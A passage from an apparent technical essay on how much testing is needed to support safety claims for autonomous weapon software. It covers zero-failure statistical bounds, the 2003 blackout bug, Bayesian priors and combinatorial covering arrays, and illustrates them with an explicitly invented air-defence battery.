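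Lee gives an example from his research group at Berkeley, which wrote the core of a modelling program called Ptolemy II in 2000. Concurrency experts helped to review the code, and the group's regression tests covered 100 percent of it. The tests ran on a two-processor machine, which handled timing differently from the single-processor machines used for development. Every use of the program ran this code, but nobody saw a problem until April 2004, when it deadlocked, meaning that processes stopped permanently because each was waiting for another. The group had found many other concurrency faults through review and testing.

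Developers learn most from a coverage figure when it is low. If a tenth of the code has never run in testing, the tests give no evidence of how that tenth behaves, and code that no requirement seems to need may do something nobody intended. But full coverage cannot reveal a requirement that the developers never wrote. The battery's software had no rule for an identical neighbour, so a coverage tool had no line of code to mark as untested.

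### The alarm that failed in the 2003 blackout

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the Ohio control room of FirstEnergy, a utility, stopped working without alerting anyone. The operators kept relying on outdated information while three high-voltage lines touched trees and shut off, and they discounted phone calls warning them of trouble. The blackout that followed cut off power to 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

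The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) recounts how GE Energy, which made the software, found the fault. A coding error allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at once. When they did, they corrupted it, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. Unprocessed events piled up until the server failed. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed too.

The two processes could collide only within a window of milliseconds, and only under an unusual combination of events and alarms on the grid. GE's engineers knew that the alarms had failed and roughly when, but they needed about eight weeks to find the cause in roughly a million lines of code. To reproduce the failure, they had to slow the system down by inserting delays while feeding it alarms.

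Mike Unum, a manager at GE Energy, said the software had run for "in excess of three million online operational hours" without triggering the bug. That is about 340 years of continuous running. The figure comes from GE, which had an obvious interest in presenting the fault as one that nobody could have caught. FirstEnergy's alarm software had also failed before, though the utility's staff said it had never failed in this way.

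Even if the figure is right, three million hours of operation count for much less than three million separate attempts to find the fault, because two processes are unlikely to collide in a quiet hour with few alarms. Unum doubted that more testing would have revealed the bug. This is plausible for more testing of the same kind, but the inserted delays did reveal it. A tester who had suspected those two processes could have inserted similar delays before the blackout.

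The software was only part of what went wrong. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report of NERC, the North American grid's reliability council, does not list the alarm failure as a cause. It attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations, including poor control of trees. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, told The Register that makers of critical systems were neglecting known ways to build robust software. Both criticisms seem fair, and better design might well have prevented the collision or alerted the operators to it. But neither criticism makes the years of trouble-free running better evidence that the fault was absent.

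### Most of the space may not matter

A tester could object that these huge totals are beside the point, because most of the cases are impossible, irrelevant or equivalent to one another. Grouping equivalent cases can shrink the space enormously:

- If the battery's 20 conditions fell into four groups of five that never affected one another, testers could try every combination within each group in 4 × 4^5 = 4,096 tests. At one a second, this would take a little over an hour instead of 35,000 years.
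- If only two steps in each 20-step process touched shared data, the 138 billion orders would reduce to the six in the track-count example. Model checkers, which are programs that search a model's states systematically, can make this kind of reduction automatically.
- If it didn't matter which battery ran which software version, testers would need to consider only how many batteries ran each. The 3.5 billion assignments would reduce to C(22,2) = 231.

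As this objection shows, a trillion combinations do not by themselves make testing hopeless. Every competent test programme groups cases, and is usually right to. But each time testers group cases, they assume they know which conditions interact.

Engineers might sensibly group the battery's conditions by subsystem, with jamming and merged tracks under the radar, the data link under communications, the intermittent signal under identification, and time since restart under the computer. If they then varied one group at a time and kept the others at harmless values, all 4,096 tests would pass, because the planted fault needs conditions from all four groups. Grouping could also have hidden the blackout bug. An engineer who believed that only one process could write to the data structure at a time would have treated the fatal order of steps as equivalent to the harmless ones. The coding error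 made that belief false, so the grouping would have been valid only without the fault the tests were meant to find.

The evidence for a grouping therefore has to come partly from outside the tests, sometimes from physics. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its developmental testing office, says that comprehensive testing of a large state space is feasible only when engineers can describe the system's performance envelope. They can then estimate what happens between tested points. This works well for a missile's range, which changes fairly smoothly with the target's height and speed, but badly for software in which a rule cuts the waiting time from six seconds to two as soon as jamming counts as heavy.

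Code analysis can also supply evidence, and so can the design, for instance if separate hardware prevents two functions from sharing data. Neither helps much if testers can't see inside a component. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that such "black box" components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

An assessor should therefore ask a programme's developers to list their groupings, give the evidence for each, and run some tests that deliberately cross the boundaries between them. For the invented battery, this list would have shown that the developers had assumed, without checking, that the time since the last restart could not affect whether the software identified a friendly aircraft correctly.

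## How many failure-free tests a safety claim needs

Testers who cannot run every combination can still draw engagement decisions at random from the operational profile. If the battery gets every one right, they can calculate an upper limit on how often it goes wrong, even without knowing which conditions interact. But a low limit requires many tests.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each engagement decision has the same probability p of leading to an unintended engagement. The battery gets one decision right with probability 1 − p, and n independent decisions in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

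(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When n is large this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests without failure | 95% upper limit on p | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 200 | 1.49% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 million | about 1 in 367,000 | 1 in 367,000 |

Twenty live firings without a failure would be expensive and look impressive, but a weapon that failed one time in seven could produce the same record by luck. The developers claim fewer than one unintended engagement in 10,000 decisions. They chose that figure themselves because the directive sets none, and supporting it takes 29,956 failure-free tests. The commander who would accept only one unintended engagement a year across 20 batteries needs about 1.1 million failure-free tests.

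A battery that meets the claim can still fail the test. If its true failure rate were 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the permitted maximum, it would have only a 55% chance of making 30,000 decisions without a failure. The developers could instead choose a rule that allows one failure, which takes about 47,400 tests and raises that chance to 75%. They have to choose the rule before testing starts, because relaxing it after a failure means the result no longer gives 95% confidence.

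The count of failure-free tests also starts again if the software changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure arising from it. Sometimes 29,000 good tests do remain valid after a small repair, for instance if separate hardware isolates the repaired function. But the small size of a repair is not enough to show that they do, since the invented update that let the battery skip radar sweeps was also small.

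Repeating the test series makes a lucky pass more likely. A battery exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single series by luck. If its developers made ten ineffective repairs and ran the full series after each, it would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. An assessor should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

### What the tests have to resemble

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and follow the operational profile. Linger (1993) explains in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* how IBM teams generated such tests. They estimated how often users gave each command, assigned the numbers 0 to 99 to the commands in those proportions, and drew random numbers to select the commands. A command that made up 46% of use got 46 numbers. A tester could do the same for the invented battery, but would have to draw whole combinations of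 conditions as they occur together in combat.

Independence is harder to arrange. Fifty decisions during one long run share the same weather, crew and drift between the two clocks, so they provide less evidence than 50 separate tests. If the test oracle detected only half of the unintended engagements, the developers would need about 60,000 apparently clean tests instead of 30,000.

A recent experiment on a missile-launch program gives some idea of how much the profile matters. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), AI coding agents wrote many versions of a program that decides from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The tests spread the points evenly over a square. A blog post, Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026), describes a rerun of the tests on a few of these programs with the points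 distributed differently. With the points bunched towards the middle, the unchanged programs failed 3.9 times as often. Changing the random seed altered the number of failures by only 10 to 20%.

This is one blogger's check on a handful of programs, and the blogger warns that the same change could have made other coding mistakes rarer. An assessor therefore cannot infer anything about a real battery from the size of the effect. But Littlewood and Strigini had already argued that engineers had no method for converting a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another, and the experiment illustrates why an assessor should not assume that the two rates are close.

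### How often the planted fault appears

Suppose each of the five conditions behind the battery's planted fault occurs in 5% of decisions. If the conditions were independent, all five would occur together in about 3 in 10 million decisions (0.05^5). An analyst might reasonably give such a rare combination low priority.

These conditions are not independent in combat, because a large attack brings jamming, which degrades both the link and the identification signal. The second column of figures below gives an invented frequency for each condition when all the conditions above it are present. The third column is for an enemy who jams heavily in half of all engagements.

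| Condition | Independent | Developers' profile | Heavier jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy jamming | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Degraded link | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Intermittent identification signal | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Merged tracks | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Long time since restart | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| All five together | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that 30,000 tests miss the fault | 99% | 55% | 0.2% |

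None of the figures in the second column is extreme. For example, the link is not degraded in four-fifths of heavily jammed decisions. Yet the combination is 64 times as common as it would be if the conditions were independent. In the third column, the enemy jams more often, and that alone makes the combination another ten times as common. The last row assumes that the testers draw their tests from the conditions in each column. If they use the developers' profile and the enemy then behaves as in the third column, the battery has a 55% chance of passing even though its error rate in war will be twice the permitted maximum.

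Linger recommends separate test distributions for functions that people seldom use but whose failure would be serious, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. This would help here because the fault appears once in 2,500 decisions under heavy jamming, so about 7,500 tests under those conditions alone would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Drawing tests from the whole profile would take about 150,000. The reduction depends on someone suspecting that jamming matters, which is easy in an air-defence battery, but nobody would have thought to set up a separate series for the presence of an identical battery close by.

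### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Civil aviation uses much lower limits. The best-known requirement, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. They note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

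*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers would therefore wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. A good estimate requires more than one failure, so a proper test would take longer.

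Driverless cars pose the same problem, though the target failure rate is not as low. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they killed people no more often than American drivers did. This is the 3/n rule applied to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and their software would have to stay the same throughout.

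Engineers have tried two ways to support a safety claim with fewer tests. One is to extrapolate from the faults already found, using "reliability growth models", which predict a program's next failure from the intervals between earlier ones. These work well for modest reliability targets. But the common faults tend to appear and get fixed early, so each later improvement takes longer. In tests of a command-and-control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to data from a program whose testers had removed six faults. The model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 faults before the program reached the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

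The other way is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version failed on one input in a million and their failures were independent, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could then measure each version's modest failure rate and use those rates to calculate the system's much lower one.

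The evidence is against this. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a version of the same missile-launch program. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on an average of 7 in every 10,000 inputs, and that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and they may misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. If the invented battery's specification told the software to skip radar sweeps under heavy jamming, three versions that followed it correctly would all skip them.

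This dependence would also be hard to discover by testing. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester could run them for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, conclude that they were independent, and estimate a system failure rate several hundred times too low.

Butler and Finelli reserve the word "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in 10 million hours. If 20 batteries ran continuously and together caused one unintended engagement a year, the rate would be about one in 175,000 battery-hours, which is in the range they call moderate. Littlewood and Strigini also observe that armed forces often accept lower safety requirements than civil operators, because a simpler and safer system may be worse at stopping the enemy. So the developers' claim, and even the commander's stricter one, is testable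 in principle. Such a claim is still at the edge of what cautious regulators have accepted. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that never allowed an assessor to assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Most of the tests would have to be simulated. Even at ten minutes each, 30,000 trials with real aircraft would take 5,000 hours of flying, and that excludes the days of continuous running that the planted fault needs to appear. Simulation can also find rare failures in far fewer runs, but only if testers can steer the runs towards them.

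### Faults that almost never appear

The arithmetic matters because many software faults cause errors too rarely to show up in testing. In 1984 E. N. Adams of IBM published data on how often individual faults caused trouble for customers. The data cover nine applications on IBM mainframes between 1975 and 1980, according to Shape of Code. Littlewood and Strigini report that about a third of the faults in the large systems Adams studied each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of running.

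Linger writes that under 3% of the faults in the same research caused nearly two-thirds of reported failures. Testing that imitates real use tends to find these frequent faults first, so a moderate amount of it can improve a program a lot. The rare faults remain, and together they can matter. Twenty batteries running continuously would encounter any particular 5,000-year fault about once in 250 years. If their software contained 100 such faults, the army would see one about every two and a half years, usually a different one each time, and repairing it would reduce the rate of these failures by only 1%.

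Some repairs would also add faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence, again from Adams, that some large systems eventually stop getting more reliable because the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

Adams's figures come from ordinary use of old commercial software, where no enemy was trying to trigger the faults, so they don't give a weapon's failure rate.

### Estimating what the tests have not yet revealed

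A simple pass or fail discards most of what happened in a test. Testers can use more of it with the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the probability that the next test will reveal something none of the earlier tests did:

probability of something new ≈ number of behaviours seen exactly once ÷ number of tests.

Suppose testers run 100 simulated engagements and record which rules the battery's software followed in each. They find seven different sequences of rules. Four appeared 60, 25, 10 and 2 times, and the other three appeared once each. The estimate is 3/100, so about 3% of future engagements should follow a sequence that nobody has seen.

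To see why this works, suppose one of the 100 tests is set aside at random. There is a 3% chance that none of the other 99 showed its sequence. A 101st test has about the same chance of showing a sequence that did not appear in the first 100.

Suppose that 30,000 clean tests of the invented battery included 12 sequences seen only once. The estimated probability of a new sequence is then 1 in 2,500, four times the error rate that the developers claim. Most new sequences would probably be harmless. But if more than a quarter of them (weighted by how often they occur) led to a wrongful launch, the claim would be false, and the developers have no direct evidence of whether that many would. They should at least examine the 12. A sequence that met four of the fault's five conditions would be recorded as an ordinary pass, but its rarity might prompt the developers to investigate it.

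The estimate depends heavily on how testers define a behaviour. If they recorded only "fired" and "held fire", they would soon see both many times, and the formula would give zero. If they recorded every radar reading, each test would be unique and the formula would give 100%. The estimate also assumes that future engagements resemble the tests, so it can be much too low if an enemy uses new tactics.

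### Whether earlier evidence can reduce the number

The main reply to this is that nobody judges a weapon on tests alone. Developers also know how they designed the software, what they have proved about it, and how their earlier products performed. Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence, can combine this knowledge with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach but found that it helped less than its supporters hoped.

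If an observer who knows nothing about a program sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, then under certain assumptions the observer should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. The observer could conclude that it had an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they had believed almost exactly that before the test.

A good track record does not justify such a strong belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the observer has no other information, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four successes in four projects, that probability is 5/6, so the chance of failure is still one in six. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and engineers have no good way to measure similarity for software.

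Conservative Bayesian methods try to use earlier evidence without claiming too much for it. The assessor states one belief that the evidence supports, and the calculation then makes the least favourable assumption about everything else. For the battery, let θ be the assessor's probability, before testing, that the software contains no fault capable of causing an unintended engagement. The least favourable assumption is that, if there is such a fault, the error rate is only just above the limit of 1 in 10,000, where clean tests are least likely to expose it. After n clean tests, the odds that the battery meets its claim are at least

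θ ÷ [(1 − θ) × 0.9999^n].

A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, which gives the number of tests.

| θ, the belief before testing | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 43,300 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand could therefore accept a quarter of the usual number of tests, a saving that could decide whether a programme is affordable. But an assessor who began less than 50% sure would need more than 30,000 tests, and only one who was already 95% sure could skip testing.

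The belief also has to set a lower limit on the error rate than the claim it supports. If the assessor were 90% sure that the error rate was at most 1 in 100,000, instead of zero, about 8,300 tests would be enough. If the assessor were 90% sure that it was at most 1 in 10,000, no number of clean tests would be enough. In the least favourable case, the rate would be at the limit whether the belief was true or false, so clean tests would be equally likely either way.

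A proof about a small, isolated part of the software might justify the 90% figure for that part. A record of earlier batteries would be weaker evidence than it looks, since Adams's data show that years without an accident don't rule out a dangerous fault. Aviation regulators faced the same problem. The guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical failure rate for software, because no available method could support one, and relied instead on good engineering practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini consider that well short of the assurance needed.

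The invented battery shows the risk of running fewer tests. Its developers might sincerely put θ at 90% because every rule in the software looks sensible. They would then stop after 7,500 clean tests, which, under their own operational profile, would have an 86% chance of missing the planted fault. An assessor should ask for θ and the evidence behind it before the results come in, because developers who choose θ afterwards can pick a value that makes their tests sufficient.

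## Choosing which combinations to test

Thirty thousand tests drawn from the operational profile have a 55% chance of missing the battery's planted fault, because its five conditions so rarely occur together in that profile. Testers can instead choose tests so that rare combinations appear as readily as common ones. Combinatorial testing does this systematically. It relies on the observation that most software failures need only a few conditions. Testers therefore pick a small number t, such as two or three, and try every combination of values for each set of t conditions, rather than every combination of all 20.

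### A small covering array

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t conditions appears at least once. When t is two, testers call the method pairwise testing. The table shows a complete pairwise array for three of the invented battery's conditions, each limited to two values. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) uses an array with the same layout to check a program on different computers.

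| Test | Jamming | Data link | Radar tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | full | separate |
| 2 | none | degraded | merged |
| 3 | heavy | full | merged |
| 4 | heavy | degraded | separate |

Testing every combination would take eight tests. These four cover all 12 pairs of values because each test covers three pairs. But they cover only four of the eight triples, and none of them combines heavy jamming, a degraded link and merged tracks.

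The saving grows with the number of conditions, since a single test of 20 conditions contains 190 pairs and 15,504 combinations of five. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide that Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives array sizes for the battery's case of 20 conditions with four values each.

| t | Combinations to cover | Tests in the array | Chance that the array contains the planted fault |
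|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,040 | 37 | about 4% |
| 3 | 72,960 | 209 | about 18% |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 1,126 | about 67% |
| 5 | about 15.9 million | roughly 6,000 (estimate) | certain |
| 6 | about 159 million | roughly 33,000 (estimate) | certain |

The two estimates assume that the array grows by a factor of about 5.4 at each further step, as it does from three to four. The guide's rule of thumb is a factor roughly equal to the number of values, here four, which would give somewhat smaller arrays.

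For n conditions with v values each, the size of a t-way array grows in proportion to v^t × log n, so adding values increases the number of tests much more than adding conditions does. A four-way array for 20 conditions with four values each needs 1,126 tests. Increasing the conditions to 25 raises that to 1,320, while increasing the values to six raises it to 6,291.

### The procedure

1. List the conditions. Some are inputs, such as target speed, and others belong to the configuration, such as the software version or the other systems on the network. Since an extra condition adds few tests, testers should include the doubtful ones.
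2. Choose the values. Testers divide a continuous quantity into ranges within which the software should behave the same way, then pick values at the boundaries and just to either side. In the guide's example, a cash machine should allow withdrawals of up to $300, but the programmer wrote "less than 300". Only a test at exactly $300 reveals the mistake.
3. Exclude impossible combinations. Testers can't simply delete the tests that contain them, because those tests may also contain pairs that appear nowhere else. They give the rule to the program that generates the array, which rearranges the other values around it.
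4. Choose t.
5. Generate the array. NIST distributes a free tool, ACTS, that does this for t up to six.
6. Run every test and judge each outcome with the test oracle.
7. Trace any failure to its combination. If a combination always causes a failure, it cannot appear in a test that passed, so testers can discard every combination that does. For the battery, they could also rerun the failing test 20 times, changing one condition each time. The wrongful launch would disappear in only five of the reruns, which would identify the five conditions. Both methods assume that the same inputs always give the same result.

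The fourth step is the hardest. The guide suggests starting with pairs and raising t until the new tests find no failures, then perhaps going one step further. This would work badly for the invented battery. If the battery had no other faults, the pairwise and three-way tests would probably find nothing, so the testers would have about a 79% chance of stopping with the fault still in place. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest looking at the history of similar systems. If none of their failures required more than four conditions, testers might cover all combinations of five. That rule is more cautious, but a new kind of weapon has no long failure history.

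### What the arrays would find in the battery

The planted fault needs five conditions together: heavy jamming, a degraded link, merged tracks, an intermittent signal and a long time since restart. An array with t of five or more must include this combination, even if nobody suspected any of the five conditions beforehand. A pairwise array might not include it. Each of its tests has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the right five values, so an array of N tests has a chance of about N/1,024, or 37/1,024 here.

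Random tests would come close to this certainty if testers gave every value an equal chance. About 3,100 of them would have a 95% chance of including the fault, and 6,000 would have a 99.7% chance. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei found that 1,126 random tests covered 98.8% of all four-way combinations in a system the size of the battery, although covering the last 1.2% took 3,768. The array also lets testers state definitely which combinations they have tried, and an assessor can check that statement.

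Neither kind of test can count towards the 30,000 failure-free tests in the developers' claim, because neither follows the operational profile. Estimating a failure rate and searching for rare combinations therefore require two separate series of tests.

Even a five-way array could include the combination that triggers the fault without exposing it. Every test needs a friendly aircraft in the scene, or the battery has nothing to fire on wrongly. The testers must also choose a large enough value for "long". If they underestimated how long crews would run the computer, as the Patriot's specialists did before Dhahran, they might use four days when the clocks take eight to drift far enough, and miss the fault.

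Other values can hide a fault too. The battery hands the firing decision to its operator when the data link is lost or the identification signal is absent. If each of these two values appeared in a quarter of the tests, the operator would make the decision instead of the software in about 44% of the tests. Combinations that appear only in those tests would count as covered even though nobody had seen how the software acts on them. The developers could avoid this by leaving the two values out of the main array and testing them separately.

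No covering array for the 20 listed conditions would reveal the variant of the fault that also needs an identical battery nearby. Adding the nearby battery as a 21st condition would make the array only slightly larger, and an array with t = 6 would then have to include the combination that triggers the variant. The developers are more likely to think of this condition if they list configurations separately from inputs, because they then have to ask what else will be on the network.

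### How many conditions real failures have needed

The case for small values of t comes from records of failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for storing scientific data, and counted how many conditions had to be true at the same time to trigger each failure. They compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. NIST later added a count for network software from a 2006 doctoral dissertation. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

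| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system | Network software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some failures caused by a single condition have been severe. On the USS Yorktown, an American warship, a zero in a database field made the software divide by zero, which crashed the network and disabled the ship. Pairwise testing would probably have missed the most complicated medical failure, which needed four conditions: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

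The planted fault needs five conditions, which is rare but within the range shown in the table. Between 2% and 4% of the failures in the browser, the server and the network software needed five or six conditions. The figure was 11% in a sixth data set, from a module that helps aircraft avoid collisions, although researchers had put those faults in deliberately. Some of the highest counts for the browser and server may be too high, because the bug reports did not always make clear which conditions mattered.

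### Whether such testing is "effectively exhaustive"

If no failure in a system needs more than t conditions, testing every t-way combination is as good as testing everything. No recorded failure has needed more than six, so NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", adding "within reason!" The page also cites studies in which such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing had found. The logic is sound, and the evidence is enough to show that pairwise testing alone is too weak for a weapon, but the limit of six is doubtful.

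One reason for doubt is that investigators can count the conditions only for failures they have explained. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, only 109 had enough detail for a count, and none of those needed more than four conditions. Even if the 109 were a random sample, by the zero-failure formula, up to about 3% of all the recalls could still need five or more. They are unlikely to be a random sample, because a failure that depends on many conditions is harder to reproduce and therefore to explain. The other 233 could contain most of the complicated cases.

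The table also covers all the failures people reported, whereas an assessor cares about the faults still present after testing. In slides titled *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn suggests that use may remove the simple faults first. The NASA system had roughly tens of users, all of them testers, and 68% of its failures needed only one condition. The share was 66% for medical devices, with hundreds of users, 42% for the server and 29% for the browser, with tens of millions each, and 17% for network software, with hundreds of millions. These five systems differ in many other ways, so the figures do not prove that use is the reason, and in 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo saw no clear difference between software in development and software in the field. But if simple faults are removed first, a well-tested weapon will have a larger share of complicated faults than the table suggests.

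In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn (2016) propose an explanation for why the numbers are so low. Their model closely reproduces the counts from two assumptions, one about how many conditions each branch in the code depends on and one about how many combinations testers have already tried. Branches do tend to depend on few variables. In the software of five airborne systems, only 50 of 7,685 branching expressions depended on five or more.

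The explanation gives an assessor limited reassurance, because a failure can involve more than one branch. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out that most of the recorded failures needed more variables than the typical branch does. In the invented battery's software, jamming and the data link each have their own one-condition branch, and the fault arises from the combined effects of several simple rules. There is no obvious reason why such a fault could not involve more than six rules, particularly in a system much larger than those NIST studied, none of which had more than about 200,000 lines of code.

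Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also mention a study of software closer to an autonomous weapon's: the Remote Agent, which planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe without human help. Pairwise tests found over 80% of two kinds of bug in the planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

### Timing, order and the oracle

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo limit their argument to software whose behaviour does not depend on complicated sequences of events and whose inputs have a small set of discrete values. They warn that the method may work less well for real-time software, though it may suit parts of it. An air-defence battery's software runs in real time and takes mostly continuous inputs, so the argument is weaker for it.

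Testers can partly cover the order of events with a sequence-covering array, a set of tests in which any t events occur in every possible order. For pairs of events, two tests are enough, because the second can run the whole list backwards. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, but 14 tests cover every order of any three. According to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, testers used this method in the operational testing of a mission-critical system in which people had to connect several devices to a laptop by hand. The eight steps had about 7,000 valid orders that differed in any way that mattered, and the testers ran 19.

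Such an array would cover the order in which the battery's link degraded and its tracks merged. But the drift between the battery's clocks depends on how long the software has been running, not on the order of events, so someone has to list running time as a condition. Events that must coincide within milliseconds, as in the 2003 blackout bug, are even harder to test, because a tester who sets only the inputs cannot make them coincide on demand.

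Thousands of tests are also of little use without a way to judge their results. A computer can easily check 6,000 simulated runs for wrongful launches, but a better check would also cover the software's internal state. Programmers can add assertions, which are statements in the code that must always be true and raise an alarm when they are not. In trials on smart cards, combinatorial tests with assertions found 80% to 90% of errors.

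Assertions would make the fault in the invented battery much easier to find. Its software discards a genuine identification reply as soon as three of the five conditions hold: merged tracks, an intermittent signal and a long time since restart. A three-way array must contain those three together. If the programmers had added an assertion that the software never discards a friendly aircraft's reply, 209 tests could expose the problem instead of roughly 6,000, even if none of them led to a launch. Somebody would have to realise that replies matter, but that is much easier than guessing the whole chain.

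### Results in industry and defence

Companies have found the method practical. *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports on ten commercial projects at six companies, in which one small team chose tests in its usual way and another used pairwise arrays. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more in total, including every defect the other teams found. One of the article's authors founded a company that sells a tool that generates such tests, so the result needs independent support. Comparisons with random testing have produced conflicting results.

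The best-known trial of combinatorial testing in the defence industry took place at Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35. The company signed a research agreement with NIST in 2010 (NIST, 2016) and then tried the method in eight pilot projects. *Introducing Combinatorial Testing in a Large Organization* (Hagar, Wissink and colleagues, 2015) reports that the two-year study improved test coverage by 20% to 50% and significantly lowered development costs. Lockheed Martin estimated savings of up to 20% in test planning and design, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Puts NIST Software Test Tool Through Pilot Examination*. Thomas Wissink, a test director at the company who co-wrote the study, told NIST (2015) that the company was still using the method and planned to extend it.

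These results are encouraging, but they varied between projects, according to a separate summary by Hagar, Kuhn and colleagues. The people reporting them also worked for the company running the pilots or for the agency that makes the tool. Higher coverage and lower costs are good reasons to adopt the method, but they don't show how many dangerous combinations remained in the software afterwards, which a weapon's assessor needs to know.

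An assessor can use the same mathematics on tests that a programme has already run, even if nobody designed them as an array. It measures their t-way coverage, the share of all combinations of values of any t conditions that appear in at least one test. In an example from Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, the existing tests for a system with 94 inputs covered every combination of values for about 95% of the pairs of inputs. Testers can then add tests for the missing combinations instead of starting again.

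The measure would have revealed a gap in the testing of the invented battery. Suppose its developers had run the 4,096 tests that vary one subsystem's five conditions at a time and keep the rest at harmless values. Those tests cover every pair of values within a subsystem, but only 7 of the 16 pairs for any two conditions in different subsystems. Their pairwise coverage is 1,690 out of 3,040, or 56%, whereas a pairwise array would reach 100% with 37 tests. All the missing pairs involve conditions in different subsystems, as does the planted fault.

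## Testing learned perception and control

A covering array works only if testers can divide each condition into ranges within which the software behaves the same way. When people wrote the code, testers can usually find those ranges by reading its rules. A neural network has no such rules. It consists of many units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes an output to other neurons. Developers train a network by having a computer adjust the weights until most of the network's outputs on a set of examples are right. A weapon can use networks for perception, such as recognising an aircraft in an image, and for control, such as deciding how to fly.

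### What testers lose

Testers have no detailed specification for a trained network. A programmer who writes "if jamming is heavy, wait two seconds" has stated what should happen, and a tester can check it. But nobody has written down what a fighter looks like in an infrared image. The developers may require the network to label 99% of images correctly, but that requirement doesn't specify which images it may get wrong. Ordinary code coverage doesn't help either, because many networks run the same lines of code on every image, so a single test can achieve full coverage.

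The test oracle also takes a lot of work, because someone has to label every test image by hand. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes how *DeepXplore*, an early tool for testing networks, avoided this by comparing several networks built for the same task. If they disagree about an image, at least one is wrong. But if they all make the same mistake, the tool misses it. Knight and Leveson's programmers often made mistakes on the same inputs, and networks trained on the same images may well do so too.

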